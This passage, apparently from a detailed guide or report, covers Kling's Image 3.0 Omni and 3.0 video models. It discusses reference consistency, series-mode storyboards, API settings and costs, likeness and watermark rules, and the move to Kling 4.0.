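Good image quality also doesn't reliably show that a model has followed its references. *DramaChain Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image models on turning storyboards into stills, using a five-point scale with 3 as the minimum for usable work. The average automated score was 2.75 for matching a character's reference sheet and 2.72 for matching the reference scene, although picture quality passed the minimum. The test included Kling's video model but neither of its image models.

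Two outside tests of Kling's 3.0 series also cover only video. The photographer Chase Jarvis saved a hoodie as an element and found that it stayed the same across different shots. Curious Refuge's *Kling 3.0 Review* tested a function that copies a person from footage and found that the face often drifted. These mixed results are a reason to test the actual subject before promising a client that it will stay the same. They don't show that Kling is generally better with clothes than with faces, because the two tests used different functions.

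The right fix depends on what went wrong:

| Problem | How it looks | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting face | The person looks like a relative | Return to the original photo, add a sharp front view and ask for fewer changes |
| Blended people | One person has another's hair, glasses or clothes | Give each person an image number and a position |
| Confused objects | The old handbag remains beside the new one | Name the exact object and write "replace", not "add" |
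| Changed logo | The letters or proportions are slightly wrong | Use a close-up as a reference, then add the real artwork |
| Missing edit | The result is almost a copy of the reference | Ask for that one change in a short, direct prompt |

These are sensible next steps, not fixes with a known success rate for Kling.

Starting from the original photo is especially useful when a client keeps asking for changes. If the client first asks for a red coat and then for snow, the user can apply both to the original in one prompt. Editing the red-coat version instead creates another chance for the face to change. In group pictures, adding people one at a time may stop them from blending together, but each new edit can alter the people already there.

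Generating the image again sometimes fixes a poor likeness. Nine versions at 1K or 2K cost about $0.25 through Kling's API, so a developer can generate several and keep the best one. If all nine have the same fault, the developer should change the references or the prompt.

The instruction "keep everything unchanged" also has limits. The model needs some freedom to change the image, and with that freedom it may alter the face too. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, found no model that had satisfactorily solved this conflict between making the edit and preserving the original.

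### Likeness, copyright and watermarks

Kling's guide includes prompts for Pixar, Ghibli, Simpsons and Marvel styles, and lists "Remove watermark" among its other edits. Including these prompts doesn't give users permission to copy a protected character or remove someone else's mark. Kling AI's terms of service, last updated on 21 April (Kling AI, 2026), are a contract with Kling AI Pte. Ltd. According to AI Creator Ops, a separate user agreement prohibits content that infringes privacy, likeness or intellectual property rights. ConductAtlas reports that the terms let Kling use uploads and results for promotion, AI training and licensing to others. Those clauses are worth checking before uploading a client's unreleased product or a private person's photo. Adobe, which offers Kling's video models in Firefly, leaves users responsible for deciding whether the output suits their project.

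ClipJury, which checked Kling's policy in June 2026, reports that free users must keep a Kling label or a "generated by Kling AI" notice unless they have written permission to omit it. In the API, a watermarked copy is optional. Alibaba Cloud leaves the watermark off by default and puts "Kling AI" in the bottom-right corner if a developer requests it. An image without a visible mark may still need a label by law. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI services to label generated content and users to declare it when they publish it. The EU's AI Act has disclosure rules for deepfakes, including images that people could mistake for real ones.

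## Making a series of related images

Image Series Mode, available only in Image 3.0 Omni, makes two to nine connected images in one job. It is useful when the same person or product has to look consistent across several pictures, as in a storyboard, a comic or an advertising campaign.

### How a series differs from a batch

Omni can also return an ordinary batch of up to nine images from the same prompt, each generated independently, according to Alibaba Cloud. For the prompt "A woman opens a bottle of coffee and drinks it", a batch of four might show her drinking in four different cafés, while a series of four should show her picking up the bottle, opening it, drinking from it and putting it down, all in the same café.

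A series is better when the pictures have to match, even if they don't tell a story, while a batch gives the user more variety to choose from when they need only one good picture. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Omni User Guide* (2026) includes a set of four perfume adverts that only need to show the same bottle. Kling AI's API documentation has a sample request for two covers in a matching style, one for each of two saved elements.

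In the API, `result_type` can be "single" or "series". Each mode has its own setting for the number of images, `n` for a batch in single mode and `series_amount` for a series, and the two are easy to confuse. Alibaba Cloud's series example sets `n` to 4, which has no effect in series mode. The job should still return four images, but only because four is the default. A developer who copies the example and changes `n` to 6 will probably still get four.

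*Generate Images with Omni* describes a third-party service that uses the same setting for the number of images in both modes. The default is one, so users of that service should set the number whenever they want a series.

### Starting from text, one image or several

Kling's guide lists three ways to start a series:

- **Text only.** This may not work everywhere. All the series examples in the guide use at least one reference image, and *Generate Images with Omni* requires a reference image or a saved element.
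- **One image.** The model can continue a story from a single picture. Kling's example prompt is "Predict the next part of the story based on this image", followed by a request for six storyboard frames. This is a quick way to get ideas, but the model makes up the plot.
- **Several images.** The user can supply each character and the setting separately. This gives the most control over how things look.

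The prompt determines how much control the user has over the story. In one of Kling's examples, three references show two rival leaders and the place where they fight. The prompt specifies who wins but leaves the six shots to the model. The prompt for a car advert, also with three references, briefly describes every shot, including the man driving, the woman checking her watch at a villa and a final view of the sea from a cliff. Describing each shot is better when a client has already approved a script.

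### Making a set step by step

On Kling's website, the user opens "Image Generation", chooses Image 3.0 Omni and switches on Image Series Mode. Clicking the mode again turns it off. The rest of the process is much the same on the website and in the API:

1. **Choose the references.** Kling recommends a plain background for a character and an empty scene for a setting. This gives the model less to copy by mistake. A stick figure can show a pose.
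2. **Describe what stays the same.** This includes the face, clothes, product, setting, light and style. Putting these details before the shots makes it clear that they apply to all of them.
3. **Write the shots in order.** Each one needs a number, a shot size and one main action. "She opens the bottle, drinks and leaves" is three actions, and a still image can show only one of them clearly.
4. **Set the number of images.** It should match the number of shots in the prompt. If the user leaves the API's default at four, a six-shot script has two shots too many.
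5. **Set the resolution and aspect ratio.** The API has one setting for each per job, so a campaign that needs both wide and upright pictures needs two jobs.
6. **Generate the set, check it and repair any bad images.**

Users can also set the number of images to "Auto", which lets the model choose it from the prompt and references. This suits a loose theme, such as a brand's summer campaign, but makes the cost less predictable. If Auto stays within the usual range of two to nine images, a set could cost between $0.056 and $0.252 at 1K through Kling's API. Alibaba Cloud and *Kling Image*, a page from the reseller fal.ai, list only fixed numbers.

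A story with more than nine shots needs more than one series. The break should come at a change of scene, where a small difference in the light or background is harder to notice. Each series should use the same original references. The last good image from one series can also serve as a reference for the next, to carry over details such as a stain on a shirt.

### Example: a six-shot café advertisement

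In this hypothetical example, which was not tested on the model, a café wants six stills to advertise its bottled coffee, Fenn. Image 1 is a portrait of the woman in the advert against a plain wall, image 2 is a sharp photo of the bottle, and image 3 shows the empty café.

The full prompt is:

> Create a six-image storyboard for a café advertisement, as realistic film stills with warm colours and soft morning light.
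>
> Use the woman from image 1, the bottle from image 2 and the café from image 3. Keep her face and hair the same in every shot. She wears a yellow jumper, blue jeans and a silver watch on her left wrist. The bottle is clear glass with a green cap and a white label that reads "FENN". There is only one bottle.
>
> She sits on the left of the table and faces right. The bottle is on the right. Sunlight comes from a window on the left. Keep the camera on the same side of the table.
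>
> Shot 1 (wide): She sits down at the table. The bottle is full and closed.
>
> Shot 2 (medium): She reaches for the bottle with her right hand.
>
> Shot 3 (close-up of her hands): She twists off the green cap.
>
> Shot 4 (medium close-up): She drinks from the bottle. The cap lies on the table.
>
> Shot 5 (close-up of her face): She smiles and looks right.
>
> Shot 6 (close-up of the bottle): The bottle is on the table, half empty, with the cap beside it and the label facing the camera. She is out of focus on the left.

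API users would replace "image 1", "image 2" and "image 3" with the labels for uploaded pictures.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | Image 3.0 Omni (`kling-v3-omni`) |
| Result type | Series |
| Number of images | 6 |
| Aspect ratio | 16:9 |
| References | 3 of the 10 allowed |
| Price at 1K | 6 × $0.028 = **$0.168** |
| Price at 4K | 6 × $0.056 = **$0.336** |

These prices are correct only if Kling charges for each image in a series. Kling AI's price list has no separate entry for a series, but fal.ai, which charges the same rates as Kling, lists a price per image on a page that offers both single images and series. BudgetPixel also prices Omni per image. A developer can confirm the charge after generating a first series, because Kling's API reports the final deduction for each finished job.

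On the website, series mode also affects the number of credits, but Kling AI doesn't give the difference.

The prompt includes details that make mistakes easy to spot. The watch shows whether the model has swapped the woman's left and right hands. The cap and the level of the coffee show whether the shots are in the right order. "There is only one bottle" should make the model less likely to put a second one in the background.

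The label has just one short word because the model is known to make mistakes in lettering. Overchat AI's *What is Kling 3.0 Image* (2026), a review by a company that offers access to the model, found that it rendered short text well but made quite a few typos in longer text.

Drafting at a lower resolution is riskier for a series than for a single picture, because running the prompt again at 4K could change all six compositions. Once the client has approved a draft set, upscaling it is safer than generating it again.

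### Replacing one image

Kling doesn't document a way to regenerate one image in a finished series. Its API has no setting for this, and a new series must contain at least two images. However, the API returns each image as a separate file with its own number and link, so the user can make a replacement in a single-image job and put it in the set.

If only one detail is wrong, a local edit is the simplest fix. For example, if the cap in shot 3 is red but should be green, the user can upload that image and write, "Keep everything else unchanged, change the red cap to a green cap." This prompt follows the editing formula in Kling AI's guide to Image 3.0.

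If the pose or camera angle is wrong, it is better to make the shot again. For shot 5, the user could upload the original portrait, the café photo and the finished shot 4, then write:

> Use the woman's face from image 1, the café from image 2, and the clothes and light from image 3. Show a close-up of her face as she smiles and looks to the right. Do not copy the pose or framing of image 3.

The original portrait is still the best reference for the face, since any small error in shot 4 would carry over into the new image. Shot 4 is useful for details the original photos don't show, such as how the model has drawn the jumper.

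Being able to replace single images matters because one mistake can spoil a set. Suppose each image has a 90% chance of being usable, and mistakes in different images are unrelated. The chance that the whole set is usable is then:

- Four images: 0.9⁴ = 66%
- Six images: 0.9⁶ = 53%
- Nine images: 0.9⁹ = 39%

The 90% is an assumption, as Kling doesn't publish a success rate. Mistakes may also be related, since a poor reference can spoil every image at once. But the calculation shows why rerunning the whole series until every image is right may take a long time, and why it makes more sense to keep the good images and replace the others. If most of the images have the same fault, the problem is probably in the references or the shared part of the prompt, and it is better to fix that and rerun the series.

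Series mode can also change a whole set at once. Kling's guide mentions batch changes to the aspect ratio and "unified optimization" of several images. For example, the user could make an upright version of the café set for phones by uploading all six stills and asking for a 9:16 version of each. The model would have to generate new pictures and fill in the areas above and below the old ones, so the new set would need the same checks as the first.

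### Checking a set

Viewing the images small and side by side, before examining each one at full size, makes changes in clothing or light obvious. These changes are easy to miss when the images appear one at a time.

| Check | How a failure shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The woman looks older in one shot, or her nose, jaw or hairline changes | Make that shot again from the original portrait |
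| Clothing | The jumper turns orange, gains a collar or loses the watch | Edit the detail, with a good shot as a reference |
| Props | The cap changes colour, the label has a different shape or a second bottle appears | Edit the bottle, with the original product photo as a reference |
| Light direction | Shadows fall to the left in one shot and to the right in the others | Make the shot again and state where the window is |
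| Left and right positions | The woman and bottle swap sides, or the watch moves to her right wrist | Make the shot again and give each position |
| Order of events | The bottle is half empty before she opens it, or the cap is back on after she drinks | Edit the prop, or make the shot again and describe its exact state |

Light direction is easiest to judge from shadows. In the café set, the window is on the left, so objects should be brighter on the left and cast shadows to the right. A shot can have the right colours even if the light comes from the wrong side.

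Viewers use left and right to work out where people are. Film-makers often follow the 180-degree rule, which means imagining a line between two people, or between a person and an object, and keeping the camera on one side of it. If shots 2 and 4 show the scene from opposite sides of the line, the woman suddenly faces left and may seem to have changed seats. A mirrored shot has the same effect. If the shot has no lettering, flipping it in an image editor may put her back on the correct side, but it also moves the watch and reverses the light.

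Some differences between images are acceptable. A close-up can have a softer background than a wide shot, and hair can move when someone turns. A change is a mistake if the story doesn't explain it. If the woman takes off her jacket in shot 2, it should be missing from shot 3, but if she doesn't take it off, its absence is an error.

To check whether the order of events is clear, the user can shuffle the pictures and ask someone who hasn't read the prompt to put them back in order. If that person can't, the set may need a clearer action or prop. This test works only for stories. For a perfume campaign, it is more useful to check whether all the pictures seem to show the same product and belong to the same brand.

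### How a model can keep images consistent

Kling has not published how Image Series Mode works. Research on storyboards and other image sets suggests several possible methods.

The simplest way to make a series is to generate each image separately from the same description and references. The images then share only what the user has supplied. If the description and references don't include the chairs in a room, for example, the chairs may be wooden in one image and metal in the next.

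A model can also generate the whole set together. All the images start as noise, and the model compares patches from different images while it removes the noise. In a diffusion transformer, the attention calculation for image i becomes:

A_i = softmax(Q_i [K_1, …, K_n]ᵀ / √d) [V_1, …, V_n]

Q_i contains a list of numbers for each patch in image i. The model compares these lists with the lists in K for the patches in all n images. It divides the results by √d, where d is the length of each list, to keep them in a manageable range. The softmax function turns them into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to combine the visual information in V. The result, A_i, updates image i. The jumper in shot 2 can therefore influence the colour of the jumper in shot 4 while the model is generating both images.

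Comparing patches across a whole set of images takes more computing power than comparing them only within each image. If each of six images has N patches, comparing patches within each image takes 6N² comparisons in total. Comparing them across the whole set takes (6N)², or 36N², six times as many.

Another method is to make the images one at a time and use the earlier ones as references. This suits a story, because shot 4 can start from the open bottle in shot 3. But errors carry forward, so if the jumper turns orange in shot 2, later shots may copy the new colour.

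*Story2Board* (2025), by Dinkevich, Levy and colleagues, uses a form of joint generation that needs no extra training. The model generates each storyboard panel alongside a shared reference panel showing the character, and blends visual details between patches that closely match. The researchers also measured how much the scenes varied in layout. This matters because six almost identical portraits would score well for consistency but make a poor storyboard. They report that participants in a user study found the results more coherent and engaging than those of earlier methods.

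*One-Prompt-One-Story* (2025), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, works on the text instead. It joins the descriptions of all the scenes into one long prompt. For each image, it then strengthens that image's description and weakens the others. Processing the scenes together is meant to help the text encoder represent the character more consistently. Kling's users also write the whole sequence in one prompt, but this doesn't show that Kling uses the same technique.

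The similarity score that Ren and colleagues used for faces can also measure how well a whole set matches. For a set of n images, the average over all pairs is:

S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(v_i, v_j), for every pair with i < j

Here v_i and v_j are the lists of numbers that represent two images, or the faces in them. A set of six images has 15 pairs. Suppose five faces score 0.8 against each other, but the sixth scores only 0.3 against each of them. The average is (10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3) / 15, or about 0.63. One face is wrong, but this can't be seen from the overall average alone, so it is better to look at the average for each image as well, which is 0.3 for the odd face and 0.7 for the others.

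Each face also needs to be compared with the original photo, because all six could match one another perfectly and still show the wrong woman. None of these scores measures the order of events, so a person still needs to check the set.

### Kling's claims and the outside evidence

In its launch guide, Kling promises better "logical coherence" in a series. In August, Kling AI said this meant that each image follows consistently from the last, without contradictions such as changes in lighting or a character's features. It also made the stronger claim that the setting and characters "remain identical" throughout a sequence.

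The evidence for this is Kling's own showcase sets, including the fight, the car advert and a five-image story based on the line "Ordinary days shine through mindfulness". They show that the mode can produce connected pictures from very short prompts. Kling doesn't say how many attempts each set took or how often the mode fails, so "identical" is best read as Kling's goal.

No published outside test seems to score complete sets from the mode. Overchat AI's review describes the feature and suggests using it for comics and product sequences, but the results it shows are single images. It praises their contrast and composition, which is little evidence of whether a character would look the same in six pictures. BudgetPixel advertises "coherent multi-shot narratives", but the blind votes on its site compare two single images made from the same prompt.

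A test could show whether series mode keeps a set more consistent than good references do on their own by comparing it with six separate jobs, one for each shot, using the same references and descriptions. An ordinary batch would not be a fair comparison, since every image in it would be generated from the whole six-shot prompt. People who didn't know which method had produced each set could score the sets with the checklist above. With 20 stories, the test would take 240 images and cost $6.72 at 1K or 2K. It would also work for the coordinated sets in Image 4.0.

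## Turning the images into video

Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni can turn a still image into a clip of 3 to 15 seconds, with or without sound. If the still is the clip's first or last frame, it fixes the composition at that moment. If it is only a reference, the model copies the look of a person, object or place from it and generates a new composition.

### The routes from still to clip

| Route | What the still fixes | What the model invents | When to choose it |
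|---|---|---|---|
| Start frame | The first picture, with its composition and light | All movement, and anything the camera reveals later | The opening composition matters |
| Start and end frames | The first and last pictures | Everything in between | The scene has to end in a particular state |
| Several reference images | The look of people, objects, places or a style | Composition, positions and movement | The parts of the scene are in separate pictures |
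| Saved elements | The look of a character or object from several angles | Composition, movement and usually the setting | The same character returns in many clips |
| Multi-shot clip | Whatever the supplied images fix | Movement within each shot, and any view without an image | A short scene needs several camera views |

Both video models accept start frames, end frames and elements, and both can make multi-shot clips. According to Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Model User Guide* (2026), the Omni model also accepts separate reference images, with a limit of seven images and elements combined, or four if the user also supplies a video.

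Using the image as the **start frame** is the simplest route and usually the best one for a carefully composed still. The prompt only has to describe what moves, since the image already shows everything else. This gets riskier as the camera moves away from the first view, because the model has to invent what the image doesn't show, such as the face of a woman seen from behind.

A saved element can supply the missing views. According to Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026), the user uploads the start frame and then attaches the element through the option "Bind Subject to Enhance Consistency". In one example, the camera moves round to the front of a girl, who looks up and smiles. The guide shows the result with and without the element, but Kling chose the example, so it doesn't show how much an element usually helps. Through the API, Video 3.0 Omni accepts up to three elements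 with a start frame.

An end frame is useful when the last picture has to be right, for example when an advert must finish on a readable label. The API accepts an end frame only with a start frame.

An edited copy of the start frame is often a better end frame than the next image in the storyboard, because neighbouring storyboard images usually show different camera views. Given a wide shot and a close-up of hands, the model has to move the camera across the table or blend one picture into the other, even though the user intended a cut. In the café example, the user could take the still of the closed bottle and ask Omni to open it and keep everything else unchanged. Both pictures then have the same camera position, and the model only has to animate the bottle being opened.

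**Several reference images** suit a scene that doesn't exist as a single still yet. The user gives each picture a role in the prompt, as in image editing. Kling AI's *Omni-Video*, the API reference for Video 3.0 Omni, has an example of a clip in the style of one image, in which a person from another image walks through Tokyo and meets two saved elements. The clip need not show any of the pictures as uploaded, so this is the wrong method for a composition that a client has already approved.

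An element saved for still images also works in video. The user can add a voice to a character element once instead of describing it in every prompt. Elements don't specify the setting, so Kling's examples often combine them with one picture of the location. One example uses elements for two boxers and a reference image for a rooftop, and its prompt describes five shots lasting 13 seconds in total.

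### Multi-shot clips

A multi-shot clip is generated in one job and contains cuts between camera views. On the website, the user turns on "Multi-Shot" and either lets the model plan the shots or chooses "Custom Multi-Shot" to describe each one. According to Kling AI, the automatic version may still return a single shot if that is more suitable. The automatic version is useful for trying an idea quickly, but a user with a finished storyboard needs the custom one.

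In the API, a custom clip has these limits:

- It can have up to six shots.
- Each shot must last at least one second.
- The lengths of the shots must add up to the length of the clip, which is at most 15 seconds.
- The description of each shot can have up to 512 characters.

Replicate's *kwaivgi/kling-v3-omni-video*, a reseller's page for Video 3.0 Omni, lists the same limits on the number and length of shots.

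Kling AI shows a six-shot snowmobile scene made from a single image, including a close-up of the vehicle, a shot from the rider's point of view and a high shot of tracks in the snow. The model had to invent most of what those shots show. That may not matter for a generic landscape, but it does for a real product whose back and sides aren't visible in the original image.

Multi-shot clips can't use end frames. Scenario's *Kling V3*, a guide from another reseller, limits end images to single scenes. It is less clear whether multi-shot clips can use a start frame. Kling's snowmobile example suggests that they can on its website, and Adobe Firefly requires a first frame for Kling clips and offers a multi-shot switch alongside it. But the API reference for Video 3.0 Omni rules out "start & end frames" in multi-shot mode, which could mean both together or either one. Developers should test a start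 frame in a short multi-shot clip before relying on it.

### Whether a storyboard can be passed on whole

Users can't send a storyboard from Image Series Mode to the 3.0 video models as a single object, because Kling AI returns each image as a separate file and the video API has no field for a series. They have to supply the images individually, but can include up to seven in one job.

Each shot's description can refer to its own image. In one example from the API reference, a couple sit in a café for two seconds and then look up at each other for three. The first description refers to image 1 and the second to image 2. A six-image storyboard could work the same way, with one image for each shot and one place left for an element. A nine-image storyboard needs at least two jobs because it exceeds both the image limit and the shot limit.

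These images are references, so the clip may not reproduce the storyboard's compositions. For example, the model could copy the woman's jumper from image 3 but place the camera somewhere else. If every composition has to stay the same, it is safer to make a separate clip from each image, using that image as the start frame, and join the clips in a video editor.

| | One multi-shot job | One clip per still |
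|---|---|---|
| Use of the stills | References | Start frames |
| Composition | May change | Fixed at the start of each clip |
| Shortest clip for six shots | 6 seconds | 18 seconds, before trimming |
| Sound | Continuous across the cuts | Six recordings to join |
| Fixing one bad shot | Rerun the whole clip or replace the shot in an editor | Rerun that clip |

The API reference gives two different maximum clip lengths, 15 seconds in its list of settings and 10 seconds in the questions at the end of the page. The 10-second limit is outdated and probably dates from Video O1, Omni's predecessor, which had that limit. One of the examples on the same page is a six-shot clip of 15 seconds.

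### What the image and video models share

Kling says it developed its 3.0 models together, which suggests that a character should look the same in a still and in a clip. The documentation supports part of this, since the image and video APIs accept element IDs from the same library and use the same kind of label for uploaded pictures in a prompt. A developer can therefore save the café's bottle once and use its ID for both the storyboard and the video. GMI Cloud's *Kling V3 Omni* also documents elements in its version of the video API.

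Both models can receive the same reference pictures, but each may interpret them differently. The finished still shows how Image 3.0 Omni drew the woman's jumper, which an element doesn't, so it makes sense to supply both.

It is less certain whether the models share anything internally. Kling AI says the whole series uses a "deeply integrated unified model training framework", which could mean one network with a single set of learned values or separate networks trained on similar data. Kling hasn't published enough to tell. The Kolors label in Kling's server response is a weak hint that the image model was developed separately.

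The API also accepts photographs and images from other generators if they meet the file limits. To find out whether Kling's stills have an advantage, a studio could animate 20 of them and 20 comparable stills from another generator, then measure how far the faces drift. At three seconds each, the 40 clips would cost $16.80 in Video 3.0 Omni's 1080p mode with sound.

### The café advertisement as a 15-second clip

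The six café stills show a woman sitting down, reaching for a bottle of Fenn coffee, opening it, drinking, smiling and leaving the bottle on the table. Each still shows one moment, so the video prompt has to say what happens during the shot. This plan, which was not tested on the model, fills exactly 15 seconds:

| Shot | Length | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wide | 3 seconds | She sits down and pulls in her chair |
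| 2. Medium | 2 seconds | Her right hand reaches the bottle and closes around it |
| 3. Close-up of hands | 2 seconds | She twists off the cap and lifts it away |
| 4. Medium close-up | 3 seconds | She drinks, then lowers the bottle |
| 5. Close-up of face | 2 seconds | She smiles and looks right |
| 6. Close-up of bottle | 3 seconds | The camera moves slowly towards the label |

The stills take up six of the seven reference places. The seventh can hold an element of the woman, made from photographs of her face at different angles.

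The image prompt began with a description of the clothes, bottle and light that applied to all six pictures. A custom multi-shot job has no place for this, because the API ignores the main prompt and uses only the descriptions of the shots. Anything important has to go into each of them. For shot 3, the user could write:

> Use the framing, hands, bottle and light from image 3. Show a close-up of a woman's hands at a café table, with soft morning light from the left. She wears a yellow jumper and a silver watch on her left wrist. She twists the green cap off the clear glass bottle and lifts it away. The white label reads "FENN". The camera does not move. Include the click of the cap and quiet café chatter in the audio.

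This is under 512 characters, but there isn't room for much more. Developers would replace "image 3" with the label for that upload.

Kling AI listed these API prices in May 2026. "Pro" is the name of the 1080p mode.

| Item | 1080p clip | 4K clip |
|---|---|---|
| Six stills | 6 × $0.028 = $0.168 (2K) | 6 × $0.056 = $0.336 (4K) |
| 15 seconds of video with sound | 15 × $0.14 = $2.10 | 15 × $0.42 = $6.30 |
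| **Total** | **$2.268** | **$6.636** |

These totals are for Video 3.0 Omni and assume that everything works the first time. Plain Video 3.0 costs more in pro mode with sound, at $0.168 a second or $2.52 for the clip. Without sound, both models cost $0.112 a second.

On the website, the February guides give the same price for both models, 12 credits a second at 1080p with sound. The café clip would use 180 credits. A Standard subscriber with 660 credits a month could make three such clips and have 120 credits left for stills and shorter tests.

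### Why it is cheaper to test in stills first

One second of 1080p video with sound costs as much as five stills, so the shortest clip, at three seconds, costs as much as 15 stills ($0.42). It is therefore much cheaper to settle details that are visible in a still, such as where the woman sits or whether the label faces the camera, before making any video.

Suppose the client rejects two versions of the café advert because of the composition and accepts the third:

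- **Testing in video:** 3 clips × $2.10 = $6.30
- **Testing in stills:** 3 storyboards × $0.168 + 1 clip × $2.10 = $2.604

Testing in stills saves about $3.70, or nearly 60%. The saving is larger in 4K, where three clips would cost $18.90, while three storyboards at 2K, a fourth at 4K and one 4K clip would cost $7.14. The 4K storyboard could differ from the approved one, so the user may prefer to upscale the approved stills.

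A silent draft at 720p shows whether the woman twists the cap naturally and whether the cuts come at the right time, which stills can't show. It costs $0.084 a second, or $1.26 for all 15 seconds. The final clip will differ from the draft, so the draft is a better test of the script than of small details.

The price of mistakes also affects the choice between one multi-shot job and separate clips. With the 90% success rate assumed earlier for the stills, all six shots would be right in only 53% of multi-shot clips. The average costs would be:

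- **Rerun the whole clip until all six shots are right:** $2.10 ÷ 0.53 = about $3.95
- **Make six three-second clips and rerun the bad ones:** 6 × $0.42 ÷ 0.9 = $2.80
- **Make one multi-shot clip and replace only its bad shots:** about $2.38

The cheapest approach is to generate a multi-shot clip and then replace any faulty shots. The replacements can use the original stills as start frames, though an editor may have to smooth the sound where they join the rest of the clip. A shot that is difficult for the model may fail repeatedly, which would raise the cost.

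### Where the stills and clips don't match

**Aspect ratio.** Image 3.0 Omni makes stills in eight aspect ratios, but Kling lists only 16:9, 9:16 and 1:1 for the 3.0 video models. Scenario says the clip has the same aspect ratio as the start image, while Adobe offers the same three ratios as Kling and a crop tool for stills that don't fit. Making the storyboard in the ratio of the finished video helps avoid an unexpected shape or crop. Cropping a 21:9 still to 16:9 removes about a quarter of its width, which could cut the woman or the bottle out of the picture.

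**File size.** The video models have the same 10 MB upload limit as the image models, so you may need to save a 4K still as a JPG first. Shrinking a 16:9 still to 3840 pixels wide also reduces the file size, without losing any detail that a 4K clip could show.

When the 3.0 models launched, their clips had a maximum resolution of 1080p (1920 × 1080), or about 2 million pixels. A 4K still has nearly 17 million, about eight times as many as the clip could show. A 2K still cost half as much as a 4K one and already had twice as many pixels as the clip needed, so a 4K still was only worth paying for if the user also needed it for something else, such as a poster.

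**Frame rate.** Kling AI lists 30 to 60 frames a second for its 3.0 video models, but Adobe fixes clips made with these models at 24. It helps to check the frame rate before combining clips from different services.

### What 4K video changed

Kling added 4K to its 3.0 video models on 23 April 2026. Each frame of a 4K clip has 3840 × 2160 pixels, about 8 million, so a 2K still is no longer large enough to fill the first frame. The model would have to enlarge it by about 40% in each direction and generate the missing detail. A 4K still is the better start frame because it has about twice as many pixels as a frame of the clip.

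Kling doesn't say at what size its video models process an uploaded image, so it is unknown how much of a 4K image's detail they use. If they shrink the image first, a video made from a 4K start frame may look little better than one made from a 2K frame. A user could test this by making two three-second clips from the same picture, one from a 4K version and one from a 2K version, for $2.52 in total.

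On Video 3.0 Omni, 4K video costs three times as much as 1080p video with sound, whatever the size of the still. It makes most sense for shots with small faces, fine fabric or lettering, and for adverts on large screens. The extra detail is hard to see on a phone. Some services don't offer 4K video. For example, Adobe's instructions from November 2026 still list only 720p and 1080p for the Kling 3.0 models.

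Kling AI (2026) describes the feature as the world's first native 4K video generation. As with the stills, "native" 4K could still involve a built-in module that enlarges a smaller result. Wonder Studios, a production company quoted in the announcement, says that ordinary upscalers tend to alter characters and that Kling's 4K output does not. This could be true whether or not Kling uses such a module.

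### Productions that have used Kling

No published account of a film or advert appears to name Image 3.0 or Image 3.0 Omni as the source of the stills. Some of the known productions probably used stills of some kind, while the makers of the others mention only video.

Three accounts involve stills or may do:

- ***Born of the Tide*** is an animated feature directed by Cao Han. In Kling AI's announcement, Cao says that some rival models turned detailed input images into generic 3D animation, while Kling kept more of the colour and texture. The team was clearly animating stills, but Cao doesn't say how they made them.
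- ***Paper Phone*** is a Chinese short film with more than 100 million views. 爱范儿's *可灵4.0首发实测，国产AI视频再次掀桌？* (2026), a hands-on test of Kling's next video model, says two young creators made the film with the help of "3.0 Omni". That name belongs to both an image model and a video model, so the film may have used either or both.
- **ReelMate**, a drama production tool from the software company Wondershare, takes users from a script to a storyboard and then to video. Kling is one of its video models. Wondershare claims a tenfold increase in the efficiency of making storyboards, but gives no method for the figure and doesn't name the model that draws them.

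The other accounts in the announcement are about video output. Jon Erwin, creator of the television series *House of David*, says Kling has been part of the team's workflow since the first season, which was before the 3.0 models existed. The production companies Obsidian and Tool praise the 4K clips for their detail and stability. Obsidian also mentions its own tool for increasing the clips' bit depth, the number of brightness levels each colour can have. This suggests that the clips needed further work before they could be used alongside camera footage.

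Kling collected these testimonials to promote its 4K feature. They show that professional studios use the video models, but offer little evidence of how often a clip is good enough or how well the image models fit into the process.

### Kling 4.0 and longer storyboards

Kling released a video model, Kling 4.0, on 15 October 2026. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to ten keyframes, which are stills that set the picture at chosen moments. 温 (2026) reports in *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* that the API opened on 21 October and would reach business customers and developers gradually. Adobe's Kling AI page also describes using images as keyframes in Firefly.

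Kling 4.0 can take a whole set from Image Series Mode as keyframes in one job, which solves the main problem with turning a storyboard into a 3.0 clip. With Video 3.0 Omni, the user has to choose between a multi-shot job, where the stills are only references, and separate clips, where the stills fix the composition. Even a nine-image set fits within Kling 4.0's limit of ten keyframes, and in a 30-second clip each image would have a little over three seconds.

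The user still has to plan what happens between the keyframes. If two neighbouring images show the same view, the model only has to generate the action between them. If they show different views, the user should request a cut in the prompt, or the model may move the camera from one view to the other.

爱范儿 tried the keyframe function on a scene of friends driving a convertible in the sun, with quick cuts between their faces. The reviewer found that the clip followed the planned compositions exactly, including the reflections in the windscreen and the palm trees in the mirror. This is one successful example, and the reviewer doesn't say how many keyframes or attempts it took.

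A storyboard can also be uploaded as a single image. 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, lists storyboards and image grids among the references Kling 4.0 accepts. Image Series Mode delivers separate files, so the user would first have to arrange them in a grid. Nine panels in a 16:9 image at 4K would have about 1,813 × 1,024 pixels each, slightly less than a 1080p frame. A grid is convenient for showing the order of events, but separate keyframes are better for setting each composition.

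Kling 4.0 also reduces some of the other mismatches. It supports 21:9 video, so a wide cinema storyboard no longer needs cropping. Its clips can have 10-bit colour, with 1,024 brightness levels for each colour instead of the usual 256, so editors can adjust a shot further before visible bands appear in a sky or shadow. Prompts can be up to 8,000 tokens long, and a single job can combine up to 15 references, including up to ten images.

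Longer clips make it even more useful to settle the storyboard first, since a mistake near the end can mean generating all 30 seconds again. The prices in the café budget apply only to the 3.0 models, so anyone moving the project to Kling 4.0 would need a new quote for the video. The storyboard would not have to change, because its six stills are within the limit of ten keyframes.

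## How the models were received and how they compare with other image generators

Most coverage treated Kling 3.0 as a video release, and few people outside the company published tests of its image models. The best outside evidence is a public blind vote, which puts Image 3.0 Omni well below the leading image models from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. Kling released a successor, Kling Image 4.0, in November 2026 and claims that it ranks much higher.

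### Press coverage

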